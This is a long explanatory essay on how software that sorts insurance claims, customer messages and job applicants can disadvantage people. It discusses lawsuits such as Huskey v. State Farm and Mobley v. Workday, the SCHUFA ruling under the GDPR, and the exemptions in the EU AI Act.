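| | White respondents (648) | Black respondents (151) | Probability of such a gap by chance, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | under 5% |
| Asked for more paperwork | 46% | 64% | under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | under 10% |

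The paperwork result is the strongest. If YouGov's respondents were a random sample, the true gap would probably lie between 9 and 27 percentage points for paperwork and between 1 and 17 for payment times. The third result is weaker, since researchers usually want a probability under 5%. Its categories also overlap at exactly three interactions, because the complaint contrasts people who had "one-to-three" with people who had "three or more", yet the percentages add up to 100.

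State Farm criticised the survey's response categories and possible lack of statistical controls. The second objection is more serious because Black and white customers may have had different kinds of damage, policies or homes, and a large water leak needs more paperwork than a broken window whoever files the claim. The complaint doesn't mention any adjustment for these differences. A news report in the AI Incident Database names Deborah Archer of the New York University School of Law as one of the survey's creators. She is also one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. This doesn't make the answers wrong, but someone independent should repeat the survey.

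Even a perfect customer survey couldn't show that software caused the gap. Human adjusters could treat people differently even without a label, so the complaint goes too far in calling the software "the only plausible cause". If the software is the only cause, the gap should equal the label's effect multiplied by the difference in how often each group gets the label. Suppose the "high touch" label raises a customer's chance of having to send more paperwork by 60 percentage points. The software would then have to flag Black customers 30 percentage points more often to produce the 18-point gap. State Farm could check both numbers in its own records, if the labels exist.

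This mechanism has a precedent in US tax audits. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025) cites research, led by Daniel Ho of Stanford and others, on how the tax agency chose people to audit. In some groups, such as people claiming a tax credit for low earners, an algorithm made Black taxpayers three to five times as likely to be audited. The agency reviewed its own data and confirmed a disparity in 2023. Fraud screening can also sustain an early bias, as in the invented visa office. The complaint quotes a consumer group: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate."

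State Farm denies the allegations. A spokesman told Bloomberg Law that the company treats all customers fairly and is "dedicated to paying what we owe, promptly and courteously". There is also a good case for sorting claims. The plaintiffs say State Farm handles about 24,000 a day. If it examined each one as closely as Wynn says it examined hers, everyone would wait for months, including the Black homeowners whose claims it now pays at once.

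### What the court has decided so far

State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, and in September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall allowed part of it to continue. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023) therefore makes no finding about State Farm's software or how it treats anyone.

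The ruling treats a delayed service differently from a refused one. Like Carmen Arroyo, the plaintiffs relied on the part of the Fair Housing Act that forbids making a home "unavailable" because of race. Kendall dismissed this claim because leaks and lost value don't make a home unavailable unless they force the owner out, and neither woman had adequately alleged that State Farm's delay forced her out. She also dismissed a claim under the section on loans and other financial assistance, because an earlier appeals court ruling held that it doesn't cover insurers.

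The surviving claim concerns discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. Insurance is such a service because lenders require it, and Kendall held that it remains one after the buyer moves in. This claim suits operational labels much better because the plaintiffs have to prove only that they got worse service, not that anyone refused them anything. On disparate impact, she held that the survey and the allegations about fraud software were enough at this stage, since a complaint needs only a plausible disparity, not an "airtight" one.

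The case then moved to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, and has stayed there. In February 2024 another judge, Sunil Harjani, had to decide which tools the plaintiffs could ask about. State Farm wanted to limit the questions to machine learning and artificial intelligence, which could have left out a simple scoring rule with the same effect. Harjani chose wider wording that covers any algorithmic tool for separating suspicious or complex claims from straightforward ones. He remarked that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told both sides to identify the tools before arguing about their effects.

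The plaintiffs had meanwhile demanded documents from seven other companies, including Duck Creek. A third judge, Jeffrey Gilbert, paused those demands while he considered State Farm's request for a protective order, which would limit what the plaintiffs could obtain. He granted the order in January 2025, though the plaintiffs may raise the matter again, and rejected most of their request to make State Farm hand over more (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025).

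Reports disagree about what has happened since. Bailey writes in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that a judge refused to dismiss the case "in March". The ruling on State Farm's motion to dismiss dates from September 2023, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, lists no second ruling on such a motion up to 19 February 2026. On that date, more than three years after Huskey sued, discovery was continuing. The court had not allowed the two women to represent other customers as a class and had granted no relief.

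Two other lawsuits against State Farm have so far produced allegations but no finding of discrimination. An Illinois property manager accused the company of presuming fraud in mostly Black postal areas, but dropped the case in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Discrimination Suit Against State Farm Dropped by Policyholder*, 2025). Two elderly homeowners in Alabama filed a newer complaint (Romero, *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*, 2025).

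Regulators may get answers sooner than the plaintiffs, because a state insurance department can ask which tools a company uses without first showing a court that the tools probably exist. Bailey reports that twelve states are testing a common set of questions for insurers about how they manage AI, after a survey found that nearly a third of health insurers don't regularly test their models for bias.

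### When an assistant answers first

Customers with a question or a complaint increasingly reach software before they reach a person. An automated assistant typically handles a message in four steps:

1. It classifies the intent, meaning what the customer wants, such as a refund, a delivery date or a cancellation.
2. It estimates the urgency from the wording, the type of problem and sometimes the customer's account.
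3. It tries to close the case by giving an answer or doing something simple, such as sending a replacement.
4. If that fails, a rule determines whether to hand the customer over to a person, and to which queue. The rule may depend on how confident the software is, how upset the customer seems, or how many attempts it has made.

Each step can keep someone from getting help. Imagine a customer of an online pharmacy writes, "Where is my parcel?" The assistant classifies this as a delivery question, marks it routine and replies with a tracking link. If the parcel contains insulin and the customer has one day's supply left, the message is still a delivery question, but marking it routine is a serious mistake. She might have reached a pharmacist if she had mentioned insulin, but she had no reason to think her wording mattered.

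Natterbox's *State of the Contact Center 2026* reports that 76% of "leaders" have formally adopted a model in which AI does the routine work and people handle "high-stakes, emotional interactions", and that customers spend 54% less time in menus where companies have replaced fixed menus with newer routing, including AI. Natterbox sells call-centre software, so its figures are weak evidence of how well the model works, but the division of labour makes sense. Someone who has forgotten a password at three in the morning is better off with software than with a queue. But software also has to recognise which interactions are high-stakes, and emotion is a poor guide. A rule that passes angry customers to staff favours people who are comfortable making a fuss, while a score that counts complaints as a cost gives those same people lower priority.

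Companies often judge an assistant by its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a human agent getting involved. It counts customers who give up the same as those who get an answer. Suppose out of 1,000 customers, the assistant helps 500, 200 give up, and 300 reach an agent who helps them. The containment rate is 70%, and 800 customers get help. The company then moves the "talk to a person" button behind two more questions, and 100 of the 300 give up before they find it. Containment rises to 80%, but only 700 customers now get help.

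A company can contact a random sample of the customers whose cases the assistant closed and ask whether their problem went away. Counting how many write again within a week takes less work, but it misses those who have given up on the company. The company should also check whether a customer's lifetime value affects the handover rule. If it does, the assistant might pass Priya to a person at the first sign of trouble but give Tom three more articles to read.

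Some lawmakers want to give customers a right to reach a person. European Union Directive 2023/2673 lets people who buy financial services remotely through tools such as chatbots ask for human intervention before they sign a contract, and in some cases afterwards. Member states had to apply it from June 2026. In the United States, two senators introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person on request.

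Such rights would help the pharmacy customer if she knew to ask. They would do less for callers to an understaffed call centre, because a customer who insists on speaking to a person still joins a queue, which the company can order by customer value. A maximum waiting time would be harder for companies to evade.

### Following a request from start to finish

Outsiders can rarely trace what happens to each person in a private company's queue. Public services are sometimes easier to study. In New York City, for example, residents report dangerous trees, and the city decides whether to inspect them and whether to do any work. It can't handle every report at once, so some have to wait.

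In *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, Laufer, Pierson and Garg (2022) used records of more than 100,000 of these requests to study the city's response as a series of decisions, testing each one for efficiency and equal treatment. Their preliminary results showed that the city's choice of which requests to act on and its scheduling of the work differed between neighbourhoods.

Testing each stage separately matters because a fair decision late in the process can hide an unfair one earlier. Suppose two neighbourhoods each report 100 equally dangerous trees. The city inspects 80 in the first and 60 in the second, then works on half of the inspected trees in each. It has worked on 40% of the reported trees in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, and the whole difference comes from which trees it chose to inspect. An auditor who looked only at inspected trees would miss this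 difference, because the rate among them is 50% in both places. An insurer's auditors could make the same mistake if they compared only "high touch" claims.

Starting with the first report still leaves out trees that nobody reported. If people in one neighbourhood have learned that the city seldom comes, they may stop calling, and the records will then show fewer dangerous trees there.

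## Who gets a callback when software grades applicants?

Large employers hire in stages, and the applicants who drop out early leave the fewest records. Employers usually manage the stages with an applicant tracking system, software that collects applications and shows recruiters where each one stands.

### One application, step by step

Imagine that Dana and 249 other people apply online for a billing job at a hospital.

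1. A parser, a program that turns documents into data, copies Dana's résumé into fields for job titles, dates and skills. If the résumé has two columns, the parser may mix them up and leave some fields wrong or empty.
2. Dana answers knockout questions, which have a required answer, such as whether she has two years' experience in medical billing. The software rejects the 60 people who give a wrong answer.
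3. Matching software compares the other 190 applications with the job advert. It labels 30 "strong", 50 "good", 60 "fair" and 40 "low", and can't score the last ten because the parser found too little in them.
4. The system lists the 190 people in order of their labels, with the "strong" ones on top.
5. A recruiter opens profiles from the top until she has a short list of eight people to call. This takes 40 profiles, made up of all 30 "strong" applicants and ten of the "good" ones.

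So far, only the 60 people who failed a knockout question have a recorded rejection. Another 150 remain "under review", but nobody has opened their profiles. When the hospital fills the job, the system may send them all the same message, or nothing. The hospital's records will then make it look as if these 150 people lost to a better candidate, although nobody compared them with one.

Suppose the recruiter is equally likely to call anyone whose profile she opens. A "strong" applicant then has a 20% chance of a call. A "good" applicant has a 4% chance, because the recruiter can open only a fifth of those profiles. Applicants with any other label have no chance. If the software labels Dana "good" instead of "strong", her chance falls by 16 percentage points. A "low" label would reduce it by only four more, even though "low" sounds much worse than "good".

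Workday, a large American supplier of personnel software, sells a feature called Candidate Skills Match that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. Its possible results are "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" and "unable to score", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Other products use numbers or letter grades. "Unable to score" means there was a problem with the software or the document, not with the applicant. But a recruiter who filters for "strong" and "good" matches won't see applicants with that result, and those applicants won't know that a plainer résumé might have helped.

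### Qualified people filtered out

In *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture studied people who wanted work, or more of it, but whom hiring processes kept overlooking. These workers included carers, veterans and people with a past illness or a criminal record. The researchers surveyed more than 8,000 of them and more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany.

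Among the employers, 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skilled jobs, which need some training but not a university degree, 94% agreed. More than nine in ten used software to filter or rank candidates, and about half screened out people with a gap of more than six months in their work history.

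The 88% is a share of employers, though people often misread it as the share of qualified candidates who get rejected. An employer that loses one good candidate a year could truthfully agree with the statement. The answers are executives' opinions, since nobody checked the rejected applications to see who could have done the job. The software was applying criteria that managers had written, and a human assistant using the same list would have made many of the same mistakes, but more slowly. The survey also predates recruiters' use of modern language models. A newer tool may recognise "accounts receivable" as billing experience, which a keyword filter would miss, but it will still reject someone for a career gap if the employer sets that rule.

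Newer figures are better evidence of how common the tools are than of whom they miss. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, cites surveys finding that more than 80% of American employers, and nearly all of the 500 largest companies, used AI tools in hiring. Workday has told a court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in less than five years from September 2020. That number includes rejections by people as well as software, and filling one job from 250 applicants means 249 rejections even if all of them are qualified. To estimate how many good candidates a filter loses, an employer could have recruiters review a random sample of the applications the filter rejected, mixed with some that passed, without telling them which are which.

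### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often respond to concerns about these tools by saying that a person makes the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how much this protects applicants with an experiment involving 528 online participants and 16 high- and low-status occupations.

Participants saw a job description and five résumés, and picked three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships in groups such as an Asian student union indicated race. In some rounds participants chose without help. In others they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had written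 them to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one group.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured one group, whether white or non-white, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, cites this result as a warning to personnel departments. Participants picked three of four qualified people, so they had to take two from one group and one from the other. Someone with no preference should favour each group about half the time, so the most biased recommendations moved choices by about 40 percentage points. Some participants followed the recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant.

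Following the AI was easy in this experiment because the four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using its recommendation to break a tie. They might have resisted more if it had favoured someone clearly worse. They were also not professional recruiters with a vacancy to fill. But many real short lists involve close calls between similar people, and a small push in the same direction every time adds up across thousands of vacancies. In one respect, applicants fare worse in real hiring than in the experiment. Participants could see all five résumés, while Dana's recruiter never opens the profiles of 150 people and so can't overrule the software about them.

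Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. So a simple test can reduce automation bias, though its effect was small compared with that of the recommendations.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that use Workday's screening tools and been turned down every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had requirements that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

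Workday replied that it only sells software. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected this as a reason to end the case. American employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as turning applicants down, whether it does that job with people or software. She relied partly on Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

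Lin illustrated the limits of an agent's role with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The CoreLogic ruling on tenant screening relied on a similar distinction, but in that case the landlord had set the criteria and the screening company won.

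Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers would have to know about this to be discriminating on purpose, so if they didn't know, nobody would be liable unless the vendor was. This is a good argument for holding vendors responsible for their own designs, though it doesn't show that Workday's design is unfair. Lin rejected the idea that Workday is an employment agency, since it screens applicants but doesn't find them. She also dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had given no facts to suggest that Workday meant to harm anyone, which left his claim of disparate impact.

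Mobley's evidence for disparate impact was mostly the number of rejections. Lin compared his rejections to a hundred similar people all failing to get a job with one employer, with Workday as the "common denominator". The strength of that evidence depends on how often such applications normally succeed. If someone with Mobley's record would get past screening 10% of the time, the chance of a hundred rejections out of a hundred is about one in 38,000. If the normal rate is 1%, the chance is 37%. Nobody had established the normal rate, but at this stage Mobley needed only a plausible claim.

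The rejection at 1:50 a.m. also has more than one explanation. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, notes that it may have come from an employer's simple knockout rule. If so, the software was automatic but did the same thing as the spreadsheet in Lin's example.

### Is a "low" score a refusal to recommend?

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged forty and over to join the age claim. The proposed group was people who "were denied employment recommendations". Workday had objected that this group would have no members, saying it doesn't recommend anyone, screen anyone out or assess who would do well in a job.

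Lin wasn't persuaded, because Workday had itself described how Candidate Skills Match grades applicants from "strong" to "low". Workday seemed to mean that its software can't reject an applicant without some involvement by the employer. Even if so, she wrote, the claim is about taking part in a decision, which is broader than automatic rejection, and someone with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation. Her definition has three parts:

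- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

This comes close to treating an operational label as the cause of the harm. Under Lin's reasoning, applicants who want a court to stop the practice need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got the job. They may need to show more to get money. The definition also leaves open which labels count, and Lin told the two sides to work out whether anything below "strong" is a denial. The label "good" removed most of Dana's chance of a call, but at a hospital with 20 applicants it might not have reduced her chance at all.

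Workday repeated its position in June 2026, telling Reuters that its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" and look only at qualifications. It may be literally true that a tool that only labels applicants doesn't make hiring decisions, but the label could still determine whose profile a recruiter opens.

### The fight over evidence

Most of the rulings in 2026 have been about who can sue and what they can see. Workday argued in January that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to employees, claim disparate impact. As HR Dive notes, two federal appeals courts had said the same. Lin disagreed, and according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* she refused in July to let Workday appeal the point immediately. Workday can still appeal it when the case ends, and a win would remove the largest group of plaintiffs.

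On 22 June, Lin allowed the claims under California's discrimination law in Mobley's case to continue. Some headlines wrongly suggested that this was a new lawsuit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday had objected to applying the state's law to applicants who live and seek work elsewhere. Lin answered that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, so the conduct took place in the state. She also held that under this law a vendor is responsible for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable.

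The same ruling let a disability claim about "proxy indicators" proceed. The plaintiffs say the software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a gap in employment, and mark people down for them. If so, a rule like the six-month gap in the Harvard survey could work against disabled people even if nobody programmed it explicitly. Lin threw out a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

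The plaintiffs have had less success in getting data. In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over the data from its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege covers the data because the company's lawyers curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Without such protection, a company might stop testing to avoid giving its results to opponents. But Workday tells the public that it tests rigorously to confirm that its tools don't harm protected groups, and outsiders can't check this. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the court has also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, which belongs to the employers.

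In September, Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs wanted to turn the case into a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people at all. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

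Another of Workday's arguments can serve as a rough test for a label effect. The plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the results were the same in both groups, either rejection or no reply. If the features made a large difference, one might expect the plaintiffs to have done better with the employers that had not switched them on.

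This would be a stronger argument if applicants normally got many interviews. Suppose switching on a feature cuts a person's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%. She will hear "no" or nothing from 96% of the employers without the feature and 98% of those with it, which will feel much the same to her. Employers that switch the feature on may also differ in other ways, perhaps because they get more applications. We could learn something from the comparison if it covered thousands of similar applicants and counted interviews, but a few people's memories of being turned down aren't enough to settle the question.

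### Is a match score a consumer report?

Applicants who can't prove discrimination might still want to know their score. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold AI to establish a right to that information. Eightfold makes hiring software used by companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants without their knowledge and scores them from 0 to 5 for employers. The law firm Akin Gump (2026) summarises allegations that the information includes social media profiles, location data and online activity, and that the software labels people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their application. Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026).

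The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets Americans see and correct their credit and tenant-screening reports, and it also covers reports for employers. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to get a report and must give her a copy before using it to turn her down. She can then ask the reporting company to correct mistakes. Kistler and Bhaumik say they had none of these protections. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) singles out the lack of a chance to correct errors.

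The dispute is over whether a match score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress passed the Act long before algorithmic hiring. But the Act defines consumer reports broadly, including information on a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a company gathers or evaluates for others to use in hiring. The label "introvert" fits that definition quite well. The plaintiffs' case is strongest if Eightfold adds information from other sources to what the applicant submitted. If it only compares her résumé with the job advert on the employer's behalf, it looks more like a tool the employer uses to review its own applications.

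A win would let applicants demand their file without proving that anyone treated them unfairly, and *Mobley* can't give them that. Dana could find out that a parser had lost two years of her experience and have them restored. She would have more trouble challenging the score itself, since a correct record can still get a 2 out of 5 and there is no plain fact to check that number against.

People below the capacity cutoff could still miss out on a copy of the report. An employer must send one before it takes an adverse action, such as refusing someone a job. An employer that never opened Dana's profile could argue that it took no action against her. A court might well reject that argument if nobody opened the profile because of her score, but Dana would first have to learn that she had been scored.

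The case began in a California state court on 20 January 2026 and had moved to federal court by the end of April.

### When many employers use the same vendor

One bad score matters less to an applicant if the next employer judges her afresh. Suppose ten employers screen the same applicants and each rejects 30%. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If they all use the same score and threshold, they all reject the same 30%.

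The average applicant passes seven of the ten screenings in both cases. But with the shared score, 70% of people pass every time and the other 30% never do, however many applications they send. Someone in the second group might reasonably conclude that she can't do the job, even though all ten rejections came from the same low score.

Real employers usually reject a much larger share of applicants than this. Dana's hospital called eight people out of 250, so 97% got no call. At such rates, many people are rejected everywhere they apply, even when employers don't use the same score.

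| Each employer rejects | Rejected by all ten if independent | Rejected by all ten with one shared score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 30% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 97% | 74% | 97% |

The effect also shrinks quickly if only some employers share the score. If two of the ten share it and each employer rejects 30% of applicants, about two people in 100,000 are rejected by all ten. This matters for *Mobley* because fewer than a fifth of the employers in the plaintiffs' accounts had switched on a disputed feature.

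Employers that use the same vendor may still score an applicant differently. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each customer sets them up for itself. Candidate Skills Match compares an application with a particular job posting, so Dana could be "low" for one job and "strong" for another. But a mistake that doesn't depend on the job would affect her applications everywhere, such as a parser that can't read her résumé or a model that marks down career gaps. Human recruiters can also reject the same person for the same reason. Many dislike career gaps, and every hospital will rightly reject a nursing applicant who has no licence.

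Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that it can hurt employers as well as applicants. In their model, two employers hire from the same pool, and each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either team. Each employer may do better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but if both switch, they can end up with worse hires overall. When one employer overlooks a good candidate, the other's recruiters might still spot her, but if both employers use the same ranking, they both miss her. If the algorithm is accurate enough, this loss is too small to matter, and the employers still do better by sharing it.

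*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) finds more mixed results in a model with many employers and a limited number of jobs. Employers that share an algorithm again generally hire weaker candidates, but more applicants get their first choice of employer. Sharing an algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who send many applications, because when employers judge independently, each extra application is another chance that one of them overrates the applicant. The number of jobs is the same either way, so a shared algorithm changes who gets hired but not necessarily how many people do.

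Both papers are mathematical, and neither measures how often real applicants are rejected everywhere because employers share a vendor. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise images, speech and text, not hiring systems. It found that every competing system got some of the same inputs wrong, and that improving one system rarely helped with those inputs. An applicant with an unusual résumé may therefore have trouble with several vendors, not only Workday.

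Workday and its customers could measure this for hiring by following the same applicants across employers. They would need to check whether applicants who score "low" with one employer score "low" with others more often than their qualifications for those jobs explain, and whether they do better where the scoring feature is off. Workday told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with those customers' consent, look up the scores.

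## When does the law count sorting as deciding?

Workday maintains that its software makes no hiring decisions, and CoreLogic won its case partly because the landlord had set the criteria. These arguments matter because many legal protections, such as a right to an explanation or to human review, apply only to decisions. Depending on the law, whether sorting counts as a decision can depend on how heavily people rely on a label, what the maker intended the software for, or whether a person looked at the case.

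In an invented example, an online lender uses software to read each customer's message and account history and label the message "agent" or "self-service". Customers labelled "self-service" get a chatbot and help pages, and cannot reach a person. Lena has lost shifts at work and writes to ask if she can pay this month's instalment late. Only an agent can agree to that, and agents agree to 60% of such requests. The software labels her message "self-service", and the chatbot sends her an article about direct debits. She misses the payment, and the lender charges her a fee and reports her to a credit bureau. If agents would have treated her like other customers, the label cut her chance of approval from 60% to zero, a label effect of 60 percentage points.

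### When a score is already a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case on what counts as a decision concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

A lender turned a woman down for a loan after getting negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the specific factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

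In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that producing a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly, to include calculating a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a score is too low.

They also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman couldn't get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works. Treating the score as merely "a preparatory act" would let companies get round the law. Carmen Arroyo had much the same problem in Connecticut, where the landlord's staff couldn't see the record and the screening company wouldn't release it.

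A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their view and challenge the result.

The ruling is a less certain guide to other labels. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, commented that a SCHUFA score isn't obviously a decision, and that the judges settled the point by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The judges gave no figure for how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score. A refusal rate can also overstate a score's effect, because banks might have refused many of the same people anyway.

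Lena's case is simpler than SCHUFA's in one way, because nobody at the lender reads her message after the software labels it, so the process is plainly automatic. She would still have to show that the label affected her significantly. A missed payment on her credit record probably counts, while a customer who only wanted to change her email address would lose a few minutes. The same label could therefore be a decision about one customer and not about another. If it is a decision about Lena, she has a right to human intervention, which she didn't get because of the label. The CJEU treats the rule as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it, but Lena can't ask for a review unless she knows that software turned her away.

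A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), dealt with what companies must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the company had used personal data to reach the result, and that a formula alone wouldn't be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

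### What the maker intended

Classification under the EU's AI Act starts with a tool's purpose, not its effects. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as human oversight and accuracy checks. Apart from safety components in products, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes selecting job applicants, evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits, and scoring people's credit. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, defines the purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

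Lena's lender would probably be outside the Act at this first step, because the list has no entry for customer support. If the software predicted how likely she was to repay and used that prediction to choose her channel, it would come much closer to the entry on credit scoring. The list does cover prioritization itself in emergency services, where it includes software that classifies emergency calls or sets the order in which first responders attend them.

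A provider can't take a system off the high-risk list by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and even the final version won't bind courts.

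### The exemption for preparatory work

The Act does provide a way out for modest tools. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it is intended to do one of four things:

- perform "a narrow procedural task";
- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
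- perform "a preparatory task" for an assessment.

Legislators exempted these tasks because they normally don't affect the substance of a decision. The draft guidelines interpret all four narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade a child is applying for counts as a narrow procedural task. Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scoring or ranking them, doesn't count, because this involves a judgement that can shape the rest of the assessment. To stay exempt, preparatory software can show an official the relevant law, but it can't recommend what to do with the case.

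The exemption also never applies to a listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Predicting who will be good at a job is profiling, though grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily. The match label that kept Dana from getting a call at the hospital would almost certainly count as profiling. The exemption mostly covers tools that handle documents without assessing the people who sent them.

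Splitting a product into parts doesn't help the provider either. The parser that copied Dana's résumé turns unstructured data into structured data, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. But if the parser feeds software that ranks applicants, the guidelines treat the two as one system.

Some risks remain even on this narrow reading. The Commission suggests that software could be exempt if it flags incomplete forms so that the office can return them. This is reasonable if the office returns them, but if nobody does, the applicant is in the same position as the bank customer whose application is stuck at "hold for documents". The draft accepts that "certain risks might remain" when a tool meets one of the four conditions, but doesn't require the provider to assess them separately.

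The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to document its reasons before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortened the database entry. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* text, but the amendment removed the requirement to give what Statewatch reproduces as "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption. A customer or journalist can therefore learn from the database that a company considers its tool preparatory, but not why. Authorities can still demand the full assessment and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties.

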